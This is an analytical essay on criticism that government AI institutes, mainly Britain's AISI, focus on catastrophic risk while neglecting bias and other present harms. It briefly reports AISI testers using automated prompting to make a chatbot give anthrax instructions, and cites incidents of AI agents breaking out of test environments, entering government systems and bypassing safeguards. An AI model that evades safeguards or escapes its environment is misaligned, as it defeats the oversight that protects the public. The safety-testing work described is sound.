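# Civil-society and AI-ethics objections to the catastrophic-risk focus of government AI institutes

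## What government AI institutes do and who criticises their focus

A government AI institute is a state body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set one up the following February. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, had no regulatory powers, and organised their work around testing. Australia, Canada, China, France, India and Singapore have since formed similar institutes, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express.

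The tests mostly concern rare and very severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one its operators can no longer control. Since 2023, digital-rights groups, trade unions, researchers who study algorithmic discrimination and several policy institutes have objected to this focus. They have mostly criticised the British institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI stands for both names.

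### How AISI works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government that began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up that department, and responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (*Machinery of Government changes*, Cabinet Office, 2026). AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year.

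AISI mostly evaluates models, testing what they can do or will refuse to do outside any particular product or setting. In a capability test, staff give the model a hard task and measure how far it gets. For its hardest cyberattack test so far, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated computer network for an invented company with sensitive commercial research. By December 2026 two OpenAI models had solved it, one of them in just over five hours and without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI described the result as the minimum the models can do. But nobody was defending the network, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. So although the result is good evidence of the models' skill, it is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a real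 company.

In a safeguard test, staff try to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. The New York Times article in The Indian Express describes how four AISI experts tested a chatbot that had refused to help them make anthrax. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. AISI's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. They report such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them.

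AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that, as of November 2026, AISI had no legal power to make developers share anything. That autumn it went 17 days without its usual access after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back. Developers also do not tell AISI's researchers how they train the leading models. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a clause in October 2026 that would give it the legal power to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

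AISI gives its findings to ministers, allied governments, British security agencies and the developers. The public sees just some of them, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. In November 2026 AISI briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks, and he asked it to publish its letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

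AISI cannot stop the release of a model. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, that its tests do not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it is not responsible for release decisions. Its findings therefore have an effect only if someone else acts on them. A developer may fix or delay the model, or ministers may use whatever powers they have elsewhere.

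### From the founding document to the present mission

The charge that AISI is too narrow owes much of its force to how broad AISI was on paper. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" as AI advanced in fast and unforeseen ways. The department then set out four areas for early tests:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning the help that a model could give to people who want to commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run large disinformation campaigns.
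- Societal impacts, among them psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and "systemic discrimination".
- The safety and security of the systems themselves, for instance how easily an attacker can break their safeguards.
- Loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The social harms were therefore on the same list as the extreme ones. In her foreword the minister, Michelle Donelan, wrote that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today", and she called the existence of others "more contentious". The department planned to build on the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has since become one of AISI's critics. The department also suggested that AISI might develop techniques for finding bias in training data, and might support a process for the public to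 report harms from AI systems already in use. Its definition of AI safety included accidental and deliberate harm, harm to individuals and to nations, and physical, social and economic harm.

AISI's founding document described these plans tentatively. Early tests would "likely" cover the four areas, and much of the research was work that AISI "may" do. The mission sentence also emphasised new developments. An institute meant to prevent surprise has good reason to study the new capabilities of new models, and discriminatory hiring tools were already a familiar problem by 2023. Critics who hold AISI to the document are right about what it lists, but their case is weaker if they treat the list as a promise of equal effort.

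The AI Security Institute now gives its mission as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Taken alone, that wording is at least as broad as the old one, since discrimination by an advanced system is a risk posed by advanced AI. The narrowing shows in the description of the work. AISI evaluates risks to "national security and public safety", and it gives these examples of its research areas:

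- cyber misuse
- safeguards
- alignment (whether systems behave as intended)
- control (how people can oversee systems that do not)
- autonomy
- human influence
- societal resilience

Manipulation is still covered, under "human influence", and AISI has published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Bias, discrimination and privacy are missing from the examples. The omission of bias, at least, is deliberate, because the government announced in February 2025 that the renamed institute would not focus on it.

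Ministers use separate measures to address other harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), spoke of protecting people from "new social harms" and named the bans on using AI to create intimate images without consent and on social media for under-16s. These measures deal with particular uses of technology, and neither makes anyone responsible for finding out whether an advanced model discriminates.

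### Three restrictions that the debate runs together

People who criticise a "catastrophic-risk focus" may mean any of three limits on an institute's remit. A government can adopt any one of them alone, and each leaves out different harms.

One way to limit an institute's remit is by type of model. A frontier-only remit covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though critics doubt that anyone can define this category, and the department itself called the term contested in 2023. Such a remit leaves out a simple scoring program that a welfare office uses to pick claimants for fraud investigation, however many people the program wrongly accuses. It does cover biased advice from the newest chatbot, even if the advice does little harm.

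A limit by severity, by contrast, restricts an institute to possible harms that are very large or irreversible. This catastrophic-only remit includes an engineered epidemic, even if the culprits used a specialised biology program and no frontier model. It excludes a frontier model that ranks job applicants lower when they have foreign names, if the institute judges severity one event at a time. However, the word "catastrophic" does not specify whether to judge events separately or together. A single rejected application is a modest harm, but thousands of employers may use the same model, and an institute that added up the rejections could reasonably call the total harm very large.

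The remaining limit is on the cause of harm, since a security-only remit covers only harm brought about by a hostile person, group or state. It leaves out accidents, such as a hospital system built on a frontier model recommending wrong doses for months. It includes voice-cloning fraud that empties one pensioner's bank account, although this is not a catastrophe and may not require a frontier model. The American institute comes closest to this pattern. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical misuse and hidden weaknesses in foreign models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its name may have changed again, since the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*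 (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

None of these three limits fits AISI exactly. In 2023 its scope included narrow systems with a "high potential for harm", so the welfare office's program might formally have qualified, although AISI now describes its work as testing leading AI systems. It also researches political persuasion, which can be far less harmful than a catastrophe. Loss of control, one of its main subjects, can happen without a hostile human, so "Security" is a poor description of what AISI studies. The limit by type of model describes AISI best. Critics who say that it looks only at catastrophes, or only at security threats, are roughly right about its priorities but overstate the case.

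Other governments have chosen different remits. Araujo and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Office as having a much broader and stronger mandate, since it regulates AI across the EU market and also evaluates general-purpose models, much as AISI does. France has given innovation more weight alongside safety. Focusing only on frontier models is therefore a choice, and a government that makes it should explain why. Araujo and colleagues offer one reason: sectoral agencies can better handle AI's effects in their own sectors, while the most advanced models change so quickly that they merit a dedicated body.

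### Who the critics are

In their summary of the early criticism, Araujo and colleagues mention the possible neglect of fairness and bias, overlap with existing bodies, and a closeness to industry that might affect impartiality. They also record a complaint from the opposite quarter, that the institutes neglect national competitiveness and innovation. So "too narrow" is not by itself a civil-society position. The civil-society critics are of four kinds:

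- Digital-rights groups campaign against surveillance and unaccountable automated decisions. The Open Rights Group, a British example, is chiefly concerned with what police forces, welfare offices and border authorities already do with such systems. In October 2023 it joined the Trades Union Congress and the campaign group Connected by Data in organising an open letter to the then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories objected that the Bletchley summit was a closed event, preoccupied with remote dangers, from which the people most affected by AI were largely absent.
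- Trade unions care about AI as a condition of work. The Trades Union Congress, the federation to which most British unions belong, wants legal protection for people whose employers use software to hire, monitor or dismiss them, and a say for workers before employers bring it in.
- Fairness researchers study how systems treat different groups of people. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, locates the harm in what identifiable companies do now. With the philosopher Émile Torres she has also argued that nobody can properly test a system for safety when its makers have not defined what it is for. Their target was the companies that pursue general-purpose AI, but the argument would apply to any institute that tests the results.
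- Policy research institutes tend to accept that a body like AISI should exist and to dispute its design. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, has argued that tests of a model in isolation reveal too little about the products that people actually meet, and that AISI needs a legal footing to get what it wants from developers and to see its findings acted upon.

The Open Rights Group and the unions object mainly to scope. Gebru's point about undefined purposes and the Ada Lovelace Institute's point about models in isolation are objections to method. The Ada Lovelace Institute's call for a legal footing concerns missing powers. A government could answer any one of these objections without answering the others. If AISI resumed bias testing, its scope would be wider, but critics who distrust laboratory tests would object to a laboratory test for bias just as they do to a simulated cyberattack.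 If Parliament let AISI block releases, that would please those who want stronger powers, but the unions would face a more powerful institute that paid no more attention to the workplace than before.

Not everyone who wants stronger powers objects to the focus on catastrophic risk. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers over model access and of a power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's report has a chapter on digital rights, but the incidents it cites as damaging public trust involve AI agents that broke out of test environments,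 entered government systems and bypassed safeguards, which are the kinds of danger AISI already studies.

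## The objection that documented harms are left out

Critics who think AISI's scope is too narrow argue roughly as follows:

1. AI and simpler algorithmic systems are already harming people.
2. The British government has built up its expertise on other dangers.
3. No other public body deals with the harms that are already happening.
4. So the people affected go unprotected.

The complaint against AISI assumes that it could have helped the people whom AI systems are harming. Critics rarely state this assumption, and several of the best-known cases give little reason to believe it. If no public body deals with a harm, the people affected are unprotected, but the government's choice of expertise matters to them only if AISI could have helped.

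### The open letter to Rishi Sunak

The Open Rights Group and its partners made this argument in an open letter sent to Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The letter had more than 100 signatories. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, they included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. The signatories told Sunak that for many millions of people the harms of AI are "felt in the here and now". Their examples included workers fired by algorithm, loan applicants profiled by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited crime-prediction software, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by a handful of technology companies.

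These examples need different remedies. A worker dismissed by an algorithm could, in principle, take the employer to a tribunal. The growing power of a few companies is a matter for competition authorities, and no test of a model would detect it. The signatories gave no figures for these harms, and they were not writing about AISI, which did not exist yet. They mainly wanted a wider agenda for the summit and an equal say for the people most exposed to AI.

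They also claimed that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) had similarly argued that July that both kinds of risk call for the same institutional capabilities, above all the ability of regulators to look "upstream" at developers. This is persuasive about legal powers, since a regulator that can demand a developer's test results can ask about bias as easily as about weapons. It is less persuasive about skills, because someone who knows how to find errors in benefit records has learned little about how to tell whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen, and vice versa.

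Some signatories were worried about the state's own use of AI. In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* (2023), the group's policy manager, Abby Burke, objected that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that also signed, complained that the policing minister was pressing forces in England and Wales to double their use of retrospective facial recognition, which compares recorded images with stored photographs. If they are right, the government's own departments were causing some of the harm from AI while it hosted a summit on the dangers of AI built by others.

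### What the documented cases involve

Particular cases provide better evidence of present harm than the letter does. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Great Britain's equality regulator, described several to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) is the uncorrected transcript.

For example, HM Revenue and Customs, which collects tax and pays child benefit, tried to identify people who were still claiming the benefit after they had left the country. Stephenson told the committee that in 63% of those cases, the people had not left permanently. Some might have come home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland to Northern Ireland, for instance, and others had never taken their flight.

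No test of a frontier model could have prevented this. The fault Stephenson described was in the data, although she offered the case as an example of AI. A clerk comparing the claims with the same travel records would have made the same mistakes. To catch the fault, officials would have had to check by other means where a sample of the suspected families were living, before acting against the rest.

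In a policing case, by contrast, testing did reveal the fault. A Home Office report of November 2025 examined the facial recognition algorithm that police use on their national database. According to Stephenson, the algorithm produced more false positives (matches to the wrong person) for black people than for others, and more for women than for men. The rate for black women reached 9.9%. If that rate applies to searches for people who are not in the database, as such rates usually do, a hundred such searches for black women would produce about ten wrong matches.

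Comparing error rates between groups is standard in model evaluation, and AISI's staff could presumably do it well. But a face-matching program is a specialised tool, so an institute that tests frontier models would not have come across it. Stephenson also mentioned that the police in London have used live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. No test of the algorithm would show this problem, and as she pointed out, where the police use the software is a policy decision even if the software makes no mistakes.

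Her remaining case involved a private company, Uber Eats. A driver could not log on to work because the app's facial recognition did not recognise him, and she said it was worse at recognising black faces. A comparison of error rates might have exposed this too. But she stressed that the driver had no obvious way to complain except by going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support.

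Critics also cite scandals abroad. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to Australia and the Netherlands as well as Britain, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The central error in Australia's best-known case, Robodebt, was a simple calculation. The government divided welfare claimants' yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded money back when the result did not match what they had declared, so anyone with irregular work could appear to owe a debt. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and its narrow risk-scoring tool counted foreign nationality against them.

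The harm is real, although the British figures come second-hand from a regulator's oral evidence and the Uber Eats case concerns one man. The neglect looks worse because these systems are simple enough that officials could have found the faults without any advanced science. But that simplicity is also a problem for the critics, because it makes it harder to see why a laboratory for frontier models should have been the one to find them.

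That difficulty is shrinking as general-purpose models move into the same uses. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that any business can now get software to scan CVs, often built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). AISI could test such a model by giving it thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often the ranking changes. A bias found this way might affect many products at once, although each vendor's instructions to the model could reduce or worsen it.

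Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, gave the committee another example, of a Norwegian man who asked a large language model about himself. The output included his correct town and roughly correct ages for his children, along with a false claim that he had murdered two of them and tried to murder the third. Testers were unlikely to find this particular claim before release, but they could have measured how often the model falsely accused private individuals of crimes.

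Frontier testing would therefore have missed most of the cases that made the critics' argument famous, but it would be relevant to a growing share of future cases. That growing share is a good reason for AISI to study bias in frontier models, which is part of what the government told it in February 2025 not to focus on.

### The change of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse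 images. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

Kyle's examples included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are documented harms, and most fraud is nowhere near a catastrophe. His changes therefore don't fit the familiar account in which critics care about the present and AISI about the future. His examples all involve a criminal or hostile user. The discrimination that critics complain of usually comes from an employer, lender or public body using a system openly and for a lawful purpose, and it is often unintended. The Ada Lovelace Institute had classed discrimination in sifting job applications as an accidental harm, alongside self-driving car crashes. The new remit still covered one kind of accident, since Kyle wanted research on dangers that come from the models themselves, but it left little room for ordinary malfunctions and unfairness.

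Birtwistle told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the explicit exclusion of bias. He objected that the government had previously committed to tackling such harms through the institute, and that it was now unclear whether there was a plan to address them anywhere else. He did not claim that only AISI could deal with bias. He added that inaction on it might turn the public against AI.

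Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if the government loses interest in companies' training data, it leaves decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. Those platforms do make the decisions, but the renaming did not cause this. AISI had no legal power to see training data under its old name either, and bias tests would not have revealed that data because they examine only what models produce.

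The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, raised another objection in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It conceded that the merit of preventing bias was open to debate, and worried instead about AI that malfunctions in electricity grids, water management or financial markets without anyone intending harm. It compared a focus on misuse to checking who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. The comparison is unfair to AISI, which kept its research on loss of control, but it does apply to the list of crimes in the announcement.

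The group also urged the American institute to keep studying both misuse and technical faults. When the Trump administration renamed that institute in June 2025, critics treated the two changes as one movement. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human-rights lawyer Rachovitsa wrote that the institute's parent agency had told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expects. AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material. Rachovitsa also objected to the American emphasis on "demonstrable risks", because risks that nobody studies will keep looking speculative. That is a good reason to continue some research on disputed harms, though people who worry about loss of control can use the same argument.

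### Whether bias was ever part of the work

Ten days after the announcement, the government gave Parliament two answers to the criticism. The first was that little had changed. In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. A spokesperson for his department had gone further, telling UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

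The spokesperson's version is wrong about the published plans. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had listed bias and discrimination under "Evaluation priorities". Like the critics, it reasoned that existing harms from current systems would probably increase as society took up AI, and it concluded that testers would need to look at systems both before and after release. The UK government's November 2023 announcement of the institute, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also listed risks to explore, ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

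The AI Safety Institute took some action on these statements. About eight months after it began as a taskforce, it reported that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as research director to lead its work on societal impacts. His appointment suggests that the institute gave the subject some importance. But societal impacts also include persuasion and psychological effects, so the appointment does not prove that the institute did much testing for bias.

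Kyle's own wording is easier to defend. Listing four areas for early tests did not commit AISI to equal effort on each, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in February 2025 that the focus had been on security from the start. Freedom of speech was not one of the four areas, so Kyle had little to withdraw on that subject. He was less fair in describing the other subject as "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". AISI did not need to decide that, because the Equality Act 2010 already prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. AISI could have measured differences in a model's output and left the legal judgement to the EHRC and the courts.

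This answer does little to defend the government. If AISI had been working on bias, Kyle stopped that work. If it had not, the government had promised the work in 2023 and neglected it for more than a year. Either way, the critics are right that the state built its expertise around other dangers, so the government's defence depends on Kyle's other answer.

### Whether other bodies deal with these harms

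Kyle (2025) gave that answer in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that his department was addressing bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The Challenge was a grant competition to develop ways to reduce bias and discrimination. In AI assurance, a reviewer, often an outside firm, checks that a system works as claimed so that others can rely on it.

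Both programmes may be useful, but they don't do what critics want. A grant can help a university or a company build a better tool for detecting bias, but it does not oblige an employer to use the tool, and it does nothing for someone a biased system has already turned down. Assurance helps most where a buyer asks for it, and a department that trusts its own records may not ask. Even if both programmes have gone to plan, neither routinely tests frontier models for discrimination, the task that Kyle had just taken away from AISI.

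His answer is stronger if it rests on the regulators, which his department's spokesperson mentioned but he did not. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, an organisation's liability under existing legislation is the same whether it uses AI or an old statistical method. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). When the human-rights committee asked about gaps in coverage, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not immediately think of anything that the three regulators present did not cover between them, although he did mention chatbots and image generators at the edge of Ofcom's remit. The claim that no other body deals with these harms is therefore false if it means that no other body has authority over them.

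A better version of the claim is that authority alone is often not enough to protect people. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked a law firm, AWO, to test this. AWO judged how well the law would protect the person affected in three invented cases: software that manages shifts at a workplace, a mortgage lender that analyses applicants' biometric data, and a chatbot that advises benefit claimants for the Department for Work and Pensions.

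| | Shift software | Mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements before use | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

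The mortgage applicant does best because the Financial Conduct Authority supervises that one sector and has strong powers, and because a financial ombudsman settles complaints free of charge. The worker relies on two regulators that cover the whole economy, the EHRC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law. The benefit claimant has only the ICO, which AWO thought took a light-touch approach to public bodies. These are lawyers' judgements about hypothetical cases, and AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a data-protection bill that never became law. But the mortgage applicant's advantage comes mostly from having a sectoral regulator and an ombudsman, so it does not depend much on that bill.

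The Ada Lovelace Institute listed areas with no such regulator that has clear overall responsibility, including recruitment and employment, parts of education and policing, retail, and central government's handling of benefits and tax. The child-benefit case falls within the last category. When Stephenson described it to the committee, she too called social security one of the less well regulated areas, and contrasted it with healthcare. Her agreement adds some support to the list because she runs one of the bodies the government relies on and has no need to take her view from campaigners.

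Even where a regulator has the powers, it may lack the staff to use them. If the EHRC suspects that a system discriminates, it can demand evidence and examine the data behind the system. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC was limited more by its capacity than by its powers. Its budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum for its legal duties, and was the same when she spoke. She said this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC had also taken on work such as gender pay gap reporting. The government had said that it would discuss regulators' future AI needs with them before its spending review, but it did not do so with the EHRC. She said the EHRC could do more with more money in areas such as social security and criminal justice, where her worst examples came from.

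Stephenson's evidence is not neutral, because it comes from a regulator asking for a bigger budget, but the budget freeze is a matter of record. Ofcom told the same committee that it employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning and has the resources to keep pace. The problem is therefore not common to all regulators, and it is worst at Stephenson's, whose main subject is discrimination.

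The ICO was more confident. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the committee that it had the powers it needed wherever a harm relates to personal data. The recent Data (Use and Access) Act will also let it compel witnesses and require outside technical reports at the provider's expense. The ICO told the committee's inquiry that the challenges were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). AWO had concluded in 2023 that neither the ICO nor the EHRC had sufficient powers, resources or information, and that they had not always used the powers they did have. The new powers answer part of this criticism, but they don't make a regulator more willing to confront a government department. Malcolm also accepted that questions remained about how to regulate the underlying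 models.

The same act also changed the rules that the ICO enforces. Data-protection law used to prohibit organisations, with some exceptions, from making important decisions about people solely by automated means. According to Computer Weekly, Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the committee that the act had "decimated" people's protection against such decisions. Malcolm replied to a similar question that safeguards remain central to the law and that the ICO will write a code of practice on them. They can both be right, because a right to contest a decision afterwards gives people some protection, but less than a ban on automating it. As the case of the driver who could not log on to Uber Eats shows, that right is of little use to someone who cannot afford to exercise it.

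None of the three regulators at the hearing can refuse approval to an AI product before it goes on sale. They learn of most harms only after a complaint or a newspaper report, and people who do not know that an algorithm assessed them seldom complain. More money would only partly fix this weakness in Kyle's answer.

The position did not improve much in the two years after AWO's analysis. In October 2025 Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI in Britain was regulated "only incidentally and not well", and he listed nearly the same gaps as his institute had in 2023: recruitment, employment, benefits and tax. The committee has since agreed, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that existing law leaves gaps in protection. So other bodies have authority over these harms, as the government maintains, but nobody actively supervises some of the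 most sensitive uses.

### Whether AISI could have protected these people

If Kyle had left the remit alone and AISI had given bias as much effort as cyberattacks, the families in the child-benefit case would have been no better off. They needed HM Revenue and Customs to check its data, and then someone independent to correct its mistakes quickly, but AISI does not hear complaints. A wider remit would not have given the Uber Eats driver a cheaper route than the courts, or made the police choose different streets for their cameras. A larger budget for the EHRC or a free complaints service would probably help people in these situations more than any new research programme at AISI.

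The government could still have lent regulators AISI's skills. Its engineers could have helped the EHRC examine a face-matching program, for example, without taking charge of the case. AISI's founding document set out a similar role, in which it would share findings with regulators and give technical support to other parts of government. But such help depends on the regulator having time to open an investigation.

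The argument is stronger for products built on frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that many regulators can examine a technology only when it is sold or used, although the developer, far up the supply chain, may be best placed to fix a fault. AISI already deals with those developers and sometimes tests their models before release. If it found that a model ranked otherwise identical CVs differently according to the applicant's name, it could alert the developer and tell the EHRC which products to examine. The EHRC would struggle to do this testing alone on its present budget, and a single employer who buys recruitment software has little reason to try.

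Such tests would be model evaluations like the ones AISI already runs. Kyle could have kept them while excluding welfare databases and police cameras. The only reason he gave for treating discrimination by a frontier model differently from fraud committed with one was that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, but the programmes he named do not do this work.

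## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention and money from other harms

When Kyle told AISI not to focus on bias, he left a gap in what one institute studies. Many critics make a larger claim, that work on catastrophic risk reduces the work anybody does on other harms. Such displacement is harder to establish than neglect, because it requires that some of the people, money or attention now going to catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to problems such as discrimination or wrongful accusation.

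In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarise what they call the "Distraction Argument", which holds that an overriding focus on improbable but enormous dangers diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised communities. According to this argument, fairness then has to wait until the speculative dangers have been dealt with. Roytburg and Miller do not judge whether the argument is right.

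In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute. The House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the near-term security risks the Lords listed were cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. AISI works on at least the first two, so a minister could follow the Lords' advice without doing anything about bias.

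*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to jobs. That may well be right, but the paper also cites other researchers who found a 21% fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, so some people were studying the subject. Showing that attention to catastrophe takes attention from jobs would require evidence that fewer people study jobs because others study catastrophes.

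Displacement could happen in at least three ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear a lot about extinction might worry less about bias, which would take pressure off politicians. An experiment can test the first step by showing alarming news to some people and not to others.
- Research effort: researchers might leave fairness for catastrophic risk, or students might never take it up. Evidence would come from individual careers, or from fairness research shrinking as safety research grew.
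- Public money: a government might pay for AISI with money that it would otherwise have given to, say, the EHRC. The best evidence would be a cut or a rejected bid that officials linked to AISI's funding.

Displacement in one of these areas does not imply displacement in the others. For example, a finance ministry can move money even if no voters change their minds.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments by two political scientists in Zurich. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. None of the 10,800 people took part twice. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. The samples were balanced for ideology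 and gender but were not random samples of either country's population.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Across the three experiments, they asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

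The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised its perceived capability of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas distraction should have lowered it. The 0.12-point increase could be due to chance, however, once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

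One result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The p-value after correction was 0.051, which is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that basis alone. The result is doubtful mainly because the third experiment, which was larger, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

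In the third experiment, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their most pressing worries, and remained so after people had read about extinction.

So a handful of alarming headlines probably does not make people care less about present harms. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may have dropped one about a benefits algorithm, and comparing readers with a control group that reads nothing cannot measure the effect of that loss. People can also rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them. Hoes made a qualified claim when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of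 long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Warnings about extinction may also not compete well for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about nearer things such as jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, critics of the catastrophic focus have the more persuasive message, at least with the public.

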